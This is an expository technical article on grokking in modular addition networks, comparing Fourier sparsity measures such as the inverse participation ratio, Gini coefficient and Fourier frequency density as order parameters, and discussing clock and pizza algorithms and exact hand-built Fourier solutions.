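# Fourier sparsity as an order parameter for modular addition networks that learn clock-like or pizza-like algorithms

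## Modular addition, Fourier frequencies and order parameters

In modular addition, the sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Since 2022, researchers have used this task as a standard test case for how neural networks learn a rule, because they know the rule in full and the networks that learn it are small enough to analyze in detail. Networks that have learned it compute with waves of a few frequencies. The degree to which their weights concentrate on those frequencies is easy to measure. It is low before a network learns the rule and high afterwards, so it resembles what physicists call an order parameter. However, networks can use the same waves in more than one way, including the clock and pizza algorithms, and it is not obvious that a single number can describe both kinds of network.

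### The task and the delay

For a modulus p there are p² ordered pairs (a, b), and each has one correct answer from 0 to p − 1. The experimenter trains the network on a randomly chosen fraction of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The network receives every number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

A small example from Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, shows why the split between training and test pairs matters. In the example, p = 5 and the training set contains (1, 2) → 3, (1, 4) → 0 and (3, 4) → 2. A lookup table fits all three pairs but gives no answer for the unseen pair (2, 4). Modular addition also fits all three, and it gives 1 for the unseen pair. Training error is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two. Unfamiliar kinds of input cannot explain a bad test score either,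 since the training and test pairs come from the same finite table.

Networks with enough parameters can simply store their training pairs, and many do so at first. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on tables of this sort, and found that a network could pick up the rule long after it had fitted its training pairs. They named the effect grokking. Their starkest run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps; accuracy on the held-out half took nearly a million. Zhao measures the delay as the ratio of the two times, which here is about a thousand. (Division is less remote from addition than it looks. For non-zero numbers, a change of labels turns division modulo 97 into subtraction modulo 96.)

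The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when around 25 to 30% of the table was used for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training shares.

Later work on modular addition most often starts from a one-layer transformer with p = 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It fitted these pairs quickly but generalised only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). In their set-up, grokking did not occur without regularisation, meaning a penalty such as weight decay that keeps the weights small. However, Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for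 their million-step run, so grokking does not always require such a penalty.

Nanda and colleagues also divided training into memorisation, the gradual formation of a general mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised part. Test accuracy rises sharply during the cleanup, when the general mechanism is already in place. The accuracy curve is therefore a poor guide to when the network changes internally, which is a good reason to look for a measure computed from the weights.

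### Weights as sums of waves

Many of the weights in such a network come in lists of length p, with one entry for each input number: the weights that connect the numbers 0 to p − 1 to one particular neuron, for instance. Write such a list as v(0), v(1), …, v(p − 1). The discrete Fourier transform measures how closely the list follows a wave that makes k full turns as x runs once round the p numbers. Let w_k = 2πk/p be the angle step of that wave, and compute two sums over all x:

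C_k = Σ v(x) cos(w_k x)

S_k = Σ v(x) sin(w_k x)

The power at frequency k is C_k² + S_k², which doesn't depend on where the wave starts. For an odd prime p, only the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are needed, because waves with k and p − k turns have the same values at whole numbers, apart from the sign of the sine. The case k = 0 is left out because it gives only the average of the list. The power share P_k is the power at k divided by the total power over frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, so the shares sum to 1.

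With p = 7 there are three frequencies, so the calculation can be done by hand. The cosine wave with k = 2 has values 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22. Multiplying it entry by entry with itself and summing gives C_2 = 3.5. Doing the same with the k = 1 cosine gives 1 − 0.14 + 0.20 − 0.56 − 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.14 = 0. The k = 3 cosine and all three sines also give zero, so all the power is at k = 2.

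| List of seven weights | P_1 | P_2 | P_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 (cosine wave, k = 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 (first digits of π) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (a single spike) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The digits of π have no dominant frequency, so their power spreads almost evenly. Random weights don't favor any frequency either, so each frequency's share of the power is 2/(p − 1) on average, which is under 2% for p = 113. One share will always be largest by chance, but with independent Gaussian weights the largest of the 56 averages only about 8%, far below the 100% of a pure wave. The spike in the last row shows that a list can be nearly all zeros and still have a perfectly flat spectrum, so sparse weights do not imply Fourier sparsity.

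For a whole matrix, one adds up the power of its lists at each frequency, then computes each frequency's share of the total. Nanda and colleagues did essentially this with the embedding matrix of their p = 113 network, which turns each input number into a vector of 128 learned values. Only six of the 56 frequencies stood out, and later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called the key frequencies. The number of key frequencies can depend on the threshold chosen for how much power is enough. Single neurons are even sparser than the matrix, and in the trained networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron's weights have one active frequency after the transform.

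Waves suit modular addition because adding a constant c to every number shifts a wave by the angle w_k c and leaves its frequency unchanged. In Zhao's complex notation, with χ_k(x) = exp(i w_k x), this becomes: χ_k(a + b) = χ_k(a) χ_k(b). Addition acts on each frequency separately, so a few shared waves can replace p² table entries. This explains why a compact solution exists, but not why gradient descent should find it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses this second question, which earlier work had not fully answered.

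### Circles, clocks and pizzas

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the two coordinates of a point on a circle, so a network that represents both places the number a at the angle w_k a. Each key frequency has its own circle, with the numbers in its own order. For p = 7 and k = 2, that order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute a sum from these circles. The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, while the pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint. Researchers dispute whether these are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two implementations of one scheme, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken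 and colleagues, 2025) argues that the networks called clocks and pizzas share the same internal geometry.

### Order parameters and control parameters

In a piece of hot iron, the atomic magnets point in random directions and cancel out. When the iron cools below a temperature called the Curie point, they begin to line up, and the whole piece becomes magnetic. The net magnetisation is the order parameter, which is zero above the Curie point and non-zero below it. Temperature is the control parameter, which an experimenter changes to move the iron from one state to the other.

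Zhao applies this idea to learning machines, defining an order parameter as a single number m(θ), computed from the network's parameters θ, that is near 0 when the network memorises and near 1 when it has a structured rule. Alignment with the known Fourier modes is one of his examples. More importantly, he adds that the number is most convincing when it is not the quantity one wants to explain. Test accuracy fails this condition because it is the quantity to be explained, and it is also coarse. If the probability of the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test pair while one wrong answer stays slightly ahead, accuracy remains at zero. A jump in accuracy may therefore only reflect a smooth quantity crossing a threshold.

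Fourier sparsity is one of several candidate order parameters. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the network's internal activations along their five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) pairs an entropy with a Fourier alignment score. The activation ratio and the entropy require no advance knowledge of the solution, so they work on any task. A Fourier measure assumes that sines and cosines are the right ingredients, which is safe for modular addition but wrong for permutations, for example. However, it is easier to interpret, because activations can collapse onto a few directions for many reasons, whereas weights concentrated on five frequencies suggest a particular family of mechanisms.

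Bi and colleagues use the training fraction, which is the natural control parameter for grokking. Weight decay would be another. Training time is less suitable, although most published curves have it on the horizontal axis, because a curve over training steps follows one system that is still changing, whereas a magnetisation curve shows the state in which iron settles at each temperature. Bi and colleagues therefore measure each network late in training, in its final regime, and compare the results across training fractions.

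### Jumps, continuous transitions and crossovers

An order parameter can change in several ways as the control parameter varies. In a first-order transition, it jumps. When water boils, for example, its density drops abruptly, and liquid and vapour coexist during the transition. Zhao sketches the equivalent for learning as a landscape with two valleys, one for memorising and one for the general solution. As conditions change, the valleys rise and fall smoothly, but the preferred state switches abruptly when the lower valley becomes the higher one.

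In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. For example, the magnetisation of iron grows from zero as the iron cools past the Curie point. The curve of magnetisation against temperature has a corner at that point, and fluctuations grow without limit as the temperature approaches it. In a smooth crossover, the curve has neither a jump nor a corner. The system passes from one regime to another, perhaps quite fast, without an exact point where the change happens.

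A phase transition is hard to distinguish from a smooth crossover because every finite system gives a smooth curve when averaged over runs. Suppose the order parameter follows m = 1/(1 + exp(−s(f − f_c))), where f is the training fraction, f_c the midpoint of the change and s the steepness. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 then has a width of about 4.4/s, which is 0.44 for s = 10 and 0.044 for s = 100. If s keeps growing with system size, the curve tends to a step, and there is a real jump in the limit. If s levels off at 100, the change is a crossover, however steep the curve looks. A curve at one size cannot distinguish these cases, and Bi and colleagues make this criticism of much of the phase-transition language around grokking. Their remedy is finite-size scaling, which compares the curve at several system sizes, with p as the size. Their evidence counts against a simple smooth crossover but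 leaves open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

### Two questions for one number

Zhao's definition has two regimes, memorising and structured rule, so it suits the question of whether a network has found Fourier structure at all. It doesn't cover which algorithm then uses that structure. The two questions also involve different experimental settings. Changing the training fraction moves networks between memorising and generalising. Zhong and colleagues instead varied the attention rate, which blends a fixed, uniform mixing of the two inputs with a learned one, and they report sharp changes between pizza and clock as it varies. A measure that changes with the training fraction may not necessarily track these changes.

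The magnetisation of iron is a vector whose length shows whether the iron has ordered and whose direction shows which ordered state it is in. The length alone is enough to locate the Curie point but not to identify the state. There is some reason to expect that Fourier sparsity likewise detects order without distinguishing the clock from the pizza, since both algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues define them, start from identical circles and differ only in what happens next. The analogy is inexact because the directions of an ideal magnet are equivalent, while the clock and the pizza use different operations. The clock multiplies and the pizza takes an absolute value, which could leave some trace in the weights.

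In a trained network that the earlier work had labelled a clock, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neurons respond most strongly when a and b are close together, a pattern previously taken to indicate the pizza algorithm. If that holds generally, the networks differ in how much their outputs depend on a − b, and there may be no clear answer to which of the two algorithms a network runs.

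## Computing the sparsity of a Fourier spectrum

Whether Fourier sparsity can distinguish a clock from a pizza depends partly on how one computes it, and published studies do this in different ways. They use different matrices, treat sines and cosines differently and apply different summary formulas. For the same network, one recipe can give the highest possible value and another the lowest. The full procedure has six steps:

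1. Choose an object, such as the embedding matrix or the weights of one neuron.
2. Transform it along the axis that runs over the p numbers.
3. At each frequency, add the sine power and the cosine power.
4. Drop the constant term, k = 0.
5. Divide by the total power, which gives the power shares P_k.
6. Summarise the shares in one number.

A common summary is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to tell whether a wave is confined to a few places or spread out:

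IPR = Σ P_k²

It equals 1 when one frequency holds all the power, and 1/m when m frequencies hold equal shares. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated directly from the definitions.

### Which weights to transform

Most analyses start with the embedding matrix and pool the power of all its columns. Only the rows for the numbers 0 to p − 1 belong in this calculation, because the extra rows that transformers often have for symbols such as "=" aren't part of the cyclic order. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 with a vocabulary of 99 symbols, and their formula runs over all 99 rows. A wave that makes 24 full turns over 97 numbers doesn't make a whole number of turns over 99, so its power leaks, mostly into two neighbouring frequencies. If the two extra rows are zero, the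 wave's IPR falls from 1 to about 0.35.

Their formula also applies a second transform across the 512 columns of the embedding. The columns have no natural order, so a frequency along that axis has no meaning. Because the formula keeps every entry separate, the second transform spreads the power of even a single-frequency embedding over about a thousand entries. Adding up the power along that axis would avoid the problem, because the second transform leaves those totals unchanged.

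One can also compute the sparsity of the neuron-to-logit map, the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits (the network's scores for the p possible answers), by taking the Fourier transform over the answers. In the p = 113 transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies reproduced this map with an error below 0.55% of its norm, or about 0.003% of its power. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency that the network barely uses, so the map is better for finding the frequencies that affect the answer.

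One can also record a neuron's activation for all p² input pairs and transform the resulting table in both directions. Nanda and colleagues did this with the logits and found 20 significant components, four products of sines and cosines for each of the five key frequencies. Activation tables need more care than weights, because a nonlinear neuron creates frequencies that its weights don't contain. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, analysed a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. With A and B as the angles that a neuron's weights assign to a and b, its activation is

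(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The terms with 2A and 2B have twice the original frequency and hold 20% of the non-constant power, so the IPR of this table is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, although the IPR of the weights is exactly 1. Sparsity values computed from activations and from weights are therefore not comparable, even for the same neuron.

### One neuron or the whole network

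The most important choice in the procedure is whether to compute a separate spectrum for each neuron. The 512-neuron network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* has p = 23, so there are 11 frequencies. Each neuron has a single frequency, so its IPR is close to 1, but together the neurons cover all 11. If every frequency has the same total power, the spectrum pooled over the network is flat and its IPR is 1/11, the lowest possible value.

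The spectrum of each neuron shows whether individual neurons specialise, while the pooled spectrum shows whether the network as a whole relies on few frequencies. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues is sparse in both senses. Its pooled spectrum has a handful of peaks, and a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of its 512 neurons. The pooled IPR cannot exceed the average IPR of the neurons, weighted by each neuron's power, because the pooled shares are an average of the neurons' shares under the same weighting and squaring is a convex operation.

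Gromov computes an IPR for each neuron's input weights and averages over neurons. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) extends this to the output weights. Each neuron in its network has three lists of p weights, one each for a, b and the answers. The paper computes an IPR for each list, averages the three, and then averages over all neurons. This doesn't check whether the three frequencies agree. A neuron that receives a and b at frequency 3 but writes its output at frequency 7 would have the same average as a useful one. Adding the power of the three lists before computing the IPR would reveal the mismatch. If the lists have equal power, frequency 3 has 2/3 of the total and frequency 7 has 1/3, so the IPR drops to 0.56.

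The average over neurons can also hide two distinct groups of neurons. Doshi and colleagues trained networks modulo 97 after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test pairs. The histogram of the neurons' IPRs had two peaks. When they removed neurons one at a time, starting from the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. Test accuracy fell when they started from the highest IPR instead, but the networks kept the memorised labels.

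A single average would hide these differences between neurons. Suppose half the neurons are perfect waves, with an IPR of 1, and the other half are random, with an IPR of about 0.04 each at this modulus. The average is 0.52, almost the same as in a network where every neuron has two equal peaks, so it is safer to publish the histogram alongside the average. A plain average also gives a neuron with almost no weight the same influence as a strong one. Weighting neurons by power avoids this.

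### Sines, cosines and the constant term

A wave cos(w_k x + φ) is a sum of a cosine and a sine, which carry fractions cos²φ and sin²φ of its power. If one treats these as separate entries, the IPR of a perfect wave is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which varies between 1/2 and 1 with the phase. Two neurons with the same frequency but different phases could then have different sparsity. Adding the two powers at each frequency before computing the IPR makes it 1 for every phase.

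A related problem is that standard Fourier transform software returns complex coefficients for frequencies 0 to p − 1, and for a list of real numbers the coefficients at k and p − k have equal power. A pure cosine therefore has two equal peaks and an IPR of 1/2. Once the constant term is removed, counting k and p − k separately halves the IPR of every real list.

Doshi and colleagues give the range of their IPR as 1/p to 1. With the ordinary complex transform, a real list can reach 1 only if all its entries are equal, and a perfect wave has an IPR of 1/2. Gromov's formula sums over all input components, of which there are 2p when a and b have separate inputs. If the two halves are transformed separately but normalised together, a perfect neuron has four equal peaks and an IPR of 1/4. Gromov plots the exact solution's value as a dashed line in the same figure, which protects against differences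 in convention provided the same code computes both values. The trained network ended below that line, and more training or more data narrowed the gap.

The constant term can make a spectrum look sparse even when the weights contain no wave. If the weights all lie near 5, almost all the power is in the constant term, so including it gives an IPR close to 1.

### Counting key frequencies

The simplest summary is the number of frequencies whose share of the power exceeds a threshold. Nanda and colleagues identified key frequencies by transforming the neuron-to-logit map and taking those with "nontrivial coefficients", which they judged without a numerical cutoff. This was easy in their main network because so little power lay at other frequencies. They also tested the selection by deleting frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably,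 while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Ablation is the best justification for a threshold, since a frequency's power alone doesn't prove that the network needs it.

Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't require choosing key frequencies. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computes the loss on the training data each time, and takes the largest loss. This measures reliance on a frequency rather than sparsity, but it needs no threshold.

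Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, turn the count into a fraction, which they call Fourier Frequency Density (FFD). Write K = (p − 1)/2 for the number of frequencies. For the embedding matrix, each frequency has a cosine norm and a sine norm, taken over the embedding dimensions. FFD is

FFD = (number of large cosine norms + number of large sine norms) / 2K

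where "large" means more than half the largest norm of the same type. Since power is the square of the norm, the threshold is a quarter of the largest power. FFD is low for a sparse spectrum, so it moves in the opposite direction to IPR. In one-layer transformers with p = 97, Furuta and colleagues found that it decreased for addition and subtraction as test accuracy improved.

For multiplication it stayed at 1.0, even though the networks learned the task. They may still have found structure that this transform doesn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplication typically needs the numbers reordered by their discrete logarithms before its waves line up. A transform in the ordinary order spreads such waves over many frequencies.

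FFD also has two technical weaknesses. It compares sines only with other sines, so it comes out too high when one type is nearly absent. For example, suppose p = 59, so that K = 29, and an embedding has one strong cosine and weak noise everywhere else. Only one cosine norm is large, but all 29 sine norms are roughly equal and count as large relative to each other. FFD is then 30/58 = 0.52, although the embedding has a single peak. The published formula also sums over only half of the p numbers. Sines and cosines are not orthogonal on that range, so a pure cosine would produce nonzero sine coefficients. The sum should run over all p numbers.

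### Participation ratio and Gini coefficient

The participation ratio is 1/IPR. It can be read as an effective number of frequencies, since a spectrum with m equal peaks has a ratio of exactly m. Unlike a count of frequencies, it needs no threshold, and weak frequencies have little effect on it.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality, compares every pair of shares:

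G = (1/2K) Σ_j Σ_k |P_j − P_k|

It is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 − 1/K when all the power is at one frequency. The values below are for p = 59, with 29 frequencies. The last column applies the same formula to norms (the square roots of the powers), as Nanda and colleagues do.

| Power shares | Count above 10% | Count above 2% | Participation ratio | Gini, power | Gini, norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
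| Three equal peaks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 2.74 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Three equal peaks with 90% in total, the rest spread evenly | 3 | 3 | 3.70 | 0.797 | 0.401 |
| All 29 equal | 0 | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The second spectrum has four frequencies, but its participation ratio is below 3 because half the power is at one of them. It is sparser than three equal peaks under one version of the Gini coefficient but not under the other. The last row shows a problem with absolute thresholds. Each frequency in a flat spectrum has 3.4% of the power, so a 10% threshold gives no key frequencies and a 2% threshold gives all of them. If sines and cosines are balanced, FFD is 0.103 for each of the first three rows, so it does not distinguish them.

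The third row matters most for trained networks, which always contain some noise. Spreading a tenth of the power evenly over the background raises the participation ratio from 3 to 3.70, although the number of peaks stays the same. It lowers the Gini coefficient on power by exactly 0.1, because G = s − m/K for m equal peaks with a total share s above an even background. The Gini coefficient on norms falls by more than half, because taking square roots enlarges small values relative to large ones. Each background frequency has about 1% of a peak's power but 11% of its norm.

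Nanda and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient on norms stayed relatively flat during memorisation and rose sharply in the cleanup phase. This late rise may partly reflect the removal of a weak background around peaks that had already formed, because the coefficient on norms is more sensitive to such a background than the coefficient on power. In the p = 59 example, reducing the background from 10% of the power to 1% raises the coefficient on norms from 0.40 to 0.67, but raises the coefficient on power only from 0.80 to 0.89. Computing both coefficients from the same checkpoints would show how much of the rise comes from this effect.

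Zhang and colleagues instead square the power once more than usual. They define the IPR as Σ s⁴/(Σ s²)², where s is already a squared magnitude. With m equal peaks, the IPR is still 1/m, but the effective number of frequencies drops from 2.74 to 1.87 in the second row of the table and from 3.70 to 3.01 in the third. Because a weak background barely affects it, their version would approach its final value earlier in training than the ordinary IPR does.

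### Comparing different moduli

For m equal peaks, the Gini coefficient is 1 − m/K, or 1 − 2m/(p − 1). It rises with p even if the number of frequencies stays the same, because the absent frequencies count towards inequality. Five equal peaks give 0.808 for p = 53, 0.896 for p = 97 and 0.911 for p = 113. Zhang and colleagues plotted the Gini coefficient during training for these three moduli and found that it rose rapidly around the onset of generalisation in each case. They rightly claim only that this pattern recurs, not that the values agree, because agreement would require the number of frequencies to grow in proportion to p − 1.

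Multiplying 1 − G by K removes this effect for equal peaks and gives back m. The result is still more sensitive to noise than the participation ratio. For the third spectrum in the table, this formula gives 5.9 effective frequencies, while the participation ratio gives 3.70. The participation ratio is the better choice for comparing spectra across moduli. How many frequencies trained networks use as p grows is a separate, empirical question.

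### What random weights give

To use the IPR as an order parameter, we need to know its value in the disordered state, when the weights are random. Suppose the p weights of one neuron are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. The sums C_k and S_k are then also independent Gaussians, so the power varies randomly between frequencies, following an exponential distribution. The expected IPR is 2/(K + 1), about twice the minimum of 1/K for a flat spectrum. For p = 59 it is 0.067, which corresponds to 15 effective frequencies out of 29, even though all 29 have the same expected power.

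For an untrained neuron, the Gini coefficient of the Fourier power across K frequencies is (K − 1)/(2K) on average, which is close to 0.5 when K is large. If it is computed on amplitudes, the square roots of the powers, it is about 0.29. A Gini coefficient of 0.5 for one neuron's power is therefore not evidence of learning.

Pooling many lists evens out these chance differences. With d independent lists, the expected IPR is (d + 1)/(Kd + 1), and the Gini coefficient on power is roughly 1/√(πd) when d is large. For the dimensions of the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, with K = 56 and an embedding of 128 columns, this gives:

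| Measure on random weights, p = 113 | One list | 128 lists pooled |
|---|---|---|
| IPR | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Gini, power | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Gini, norms | 0.29 | 0.02 |

A Gini coefficient of 0.3 on power would be well above chance for the embedding matrix but below the chance average for a single neuron. The IPR baseline falls as p grows, so comparisons across moduli should correct for it, for example by subtracting the baseline from the IPR and dividing the result by one minus the baseline. The random value is then 0, and the value for a single pure wave is still 1.

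Zhang and colleagues measured baselines for their transformer's embedding. Random Gaussian initial weights had a Gini coefficient near zero. A network with fixed random Fourier features had a higher coefficient, and the trained network's was more than three times higher than that. For the third and most informative baseline, they took the trained weights at step 100,000, when generalisation peaked, and randomly permuted the entries of the matrix. The Gini coefficient fell back to the random level. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so the high value cannot come from their distribution alone, such as from many near-zero entries.

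A further test also suggests that weight decay does not produce the apparent sparsity by itself. The Gini coefficient still rose sharply with weight decay switched off. Stronger weight decay did raise the final values, so Gini coefficients are not directly comparable between networks trained with different weight decay.

However, the near-zero value for random weights doesn't fit the formula in the paper. That formula treats every frequency and embedding dimension as a separate entry, so Gaussian weights would give about 0.5, as for a single list. Summing the power over the 512 embedding dimensions first would give about 0.025, which matches the reported baseline, so the published curves may have been computed this way. The contrast between trained and shuffled weights holds either way, but anyone who reuses the measure should recompute the random baseline with their own code instead of assuming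 it is zero.

Permuting single entries is also a rather lenient control, because it breaks up each number's row as well as the order of the numbers, so the columns of the embedding no longer vary together. A stricter control permutes whole rows, which leaves the set of embedding vectors intact and only reassigns them to different numbers. An embedding with five frequencies lies in a space of 10 dimensions, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Permuting its rows makes it behave like 10 random lists instead of 128, and its Gini coefficient on power is then about 0.18 instead of 0.05 if the five frequencies are equally strong. The Gini coefficient of a fully trained network is far above both values. Early in training, when the peaks are only starting to form, the row-permuted baseline is the safer comparison.

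## Exact Fourier solutions and the number of frequencies networks use

Random weights give the bottom of the scale for a sparsity measure, and weights that demonstrably solve the task give the top. For modular addition, such weights can be written down by hand, as Gromov did for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. Every neuron in his solution has a single frequency, which sets how sparse a neuron should be. But the number of different frequencies in the whole network varies. Some trained networks have three, and others have every frequency the modulus allows.

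### A solution written by hand

The network receives a and b as one-hot vectors, lists of p entries with a 1 at the position of the number and 0 elsewhere. Each neuron therefore has a separate weight for every value of a, every value of b and every answer c. For a neuron with frequency k, Gromov sets these weights to

- cos(w_k a + φ_L) for the first input,
- cos(w_k b + φ_R) for the second input,
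- cos(w_k c + φ_L + φ_R) for the answer.

The input phases φ_L and φ_R are random and differ from neuron to neuron, but the output phase is always their sum. The construction depends on this sum condition.

Write A = w_k a + φ_L and B = w_k b + φ_R. The neuron computes (cos A + cos B)², which expands into the five terms given in the previous section. The network then multiplies each term by the output wave. Since cos x cos y = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y), this gives nine waves:

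| Term of the square | Wave in the logit for c | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 1 | φ_L + φ_R |
| ½ cos 2A | 2a − c | ¼ | φ_L − φ_R |
| ½ cos 2A | 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ_L + φ_R |
| ½ cos 2B | 2b − c | ¼ | φ_R − φ_L |
| ½ cos 2B | 2b + c | ¼ | φ_L + 3φ_R |
| cos(A + B) | a + b − c | ½ | none |
| cos(A + B) | a + b + c | ½ | 2φ_L + 2φ_R |
| cos(A − B) | a − b − c | ½ | −2φ_R |
| cos(A − B) | a − b + c | ½ | 2φ_L |

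Only the wave in a + b − c has no phase left over. It has the same sign and position in every neuron of that frequency, so it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The other eight are shifted at random from neuron to neuron and mostly cancel. What remains is a sum of terms ½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. (If a neuron had the same phase for both inputs, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c would also lose their leftover phase and survive.)

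The cancellation needs many neurons. For one random neuron, the eight unwanted waves together have a standard deviation of about 1, twice the peak of the wanted wave. Over N neurons, the wanted waves add up to N/2 at the correct answer and the unwanted ones to roughly √N. With 100 neurons, these sums are 50 and about 10, and with 10,000 they are 5,000 and about 100. Gromov points out that extra width therefore adds redundancy instead of new features, since each frequency appears several times with different phases.

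His trained networks came close to this solution. The difference between the output phase and the sum of the input phases was strongly peaked around zero, more so with the AdamW optimiser than with plain gradient descent. The trained phases were not independent, and they cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases do.

Each of the three lists of weights is a pure wave, so its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 whatever its phase. An IPR of 1 is therefore not enough to show that the network works. If the output phases were random too, every neuron would still have an IPR of 1, but the wave in a + b − c would cancel along with the rest. A sparsity value near 1 should be reported with a check on the phases.

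### ReLU and longer sums

Most trained networks use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, instead of a square. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that the same cosine weights still work. The first step is to write cos A + cos B as 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2). After ReLU, averaging over random phases leaves a multiple of |cos((A + B)/2)|. This function repeats each time A + B advances by a full turn, so it contains a wave cos(A + B), the same ingredient that the square provides. A neuron's average contribution to the logit for c is

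(4/3π²) cos(w_k(a + b − c)) ≈ 0.135 cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The unwanted part has a standard deviation of about 0.48, or 3.6 times the peak of the wanted wave. With quadratic activations, the ratio is about 2. Canceling the unwanted part equally well therefore takes about three times as many neurons with ReLU, which fits Gromov's observation that his weights reach 100% accuracy with ReLU only at greater width.

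The two activations share an even part, which gives the same output for x and −x. ReLU is x/2 + |x|/2, and the network relies on the even term, |x|/2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained a network with ReLU at p = 23 and then swapped the activation. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³, which have no even part. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, networks trained with squares or ReLU generalised well under suitable weight decay, while networks trained with tanh, which also has no even part, generalised poorly.

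*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the solution to sums of S numbers. Each neuron raises the sum of S input waves to the power S, and its output phase is the sum of the S input phases. The expanded power includes the product of all S cosines, which contains the wanted wave. The height of this wave per neuron is S!/2^S, or ½ for two summands and 1.5 for four. The unwanted waves grow much faster, with a standard deviation relative to the wanted peak of about 2 for two summands, 5 for three and 13 for four. The width needed for the same accuracy therefore rises roughly sixfold with each extra summand. In the paper's tests at p = 23, the required width increases exponentially.

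In the exact solution, a neuron's IPR is 1 for any number of summands. The paper also reports training a 5,000-neuron network to add four numbers modulo 11. The average IPR rose throughout training, and the distribution over neurons moved towards 1.

For sums with coefficients, such as 2a + 3b, the exact solution multiplies a neuron's frequency by the coefficient of each input, so the neuron's lists have different frequencies. Each list still has an IPR of 1, but adding their power before computing the IPR, which is a good check for plain addition, would give about 1/3 for a perfect neuron.

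### The gain from more frequencies

A single frequency is enough in principle to compute modular addition, because for a prime p, cos(w_k(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum only at the correct answer. However, wrong answers one step away on that frequency's circle have logits nearly as high. Additional frequencies order the numbers differently, so an answer that is close on one circle is usually far on another.

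The effect is large. The table compares three sets of frequencies for p = 113, each with equal amplitudes that add up to 1. The middle row uses the five key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

| Frequencies | Logit of the correct answer | Highest wrong logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| Five key frequencies | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 1 | −0.009 | 1.009 |

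A single frequency needs an amplitude of about 3,200 to put the correct logit 5 units above every other. The five key frequencies need a total amplitude of about 10, and all 56 need about 5. Weight decay therefore penalizes the single-frequency solution heavily, but going from five frequencies to 56 only halves the total amplitude.

The difference also appears in the ReLU proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. The proof allows any non-zero frequencies, even the same one for every neuron, so it must cover the worst case. For p = 113, its bound on the probability of a wrong answer is informative only above about 9 billion neurons. If the neurons are spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, the same argument requires only about 21,000, which shows how much frequency diversity helps. Both figures are far above the 512 neurons of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, because the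 proof assumes random phases and uses a loose inequality.

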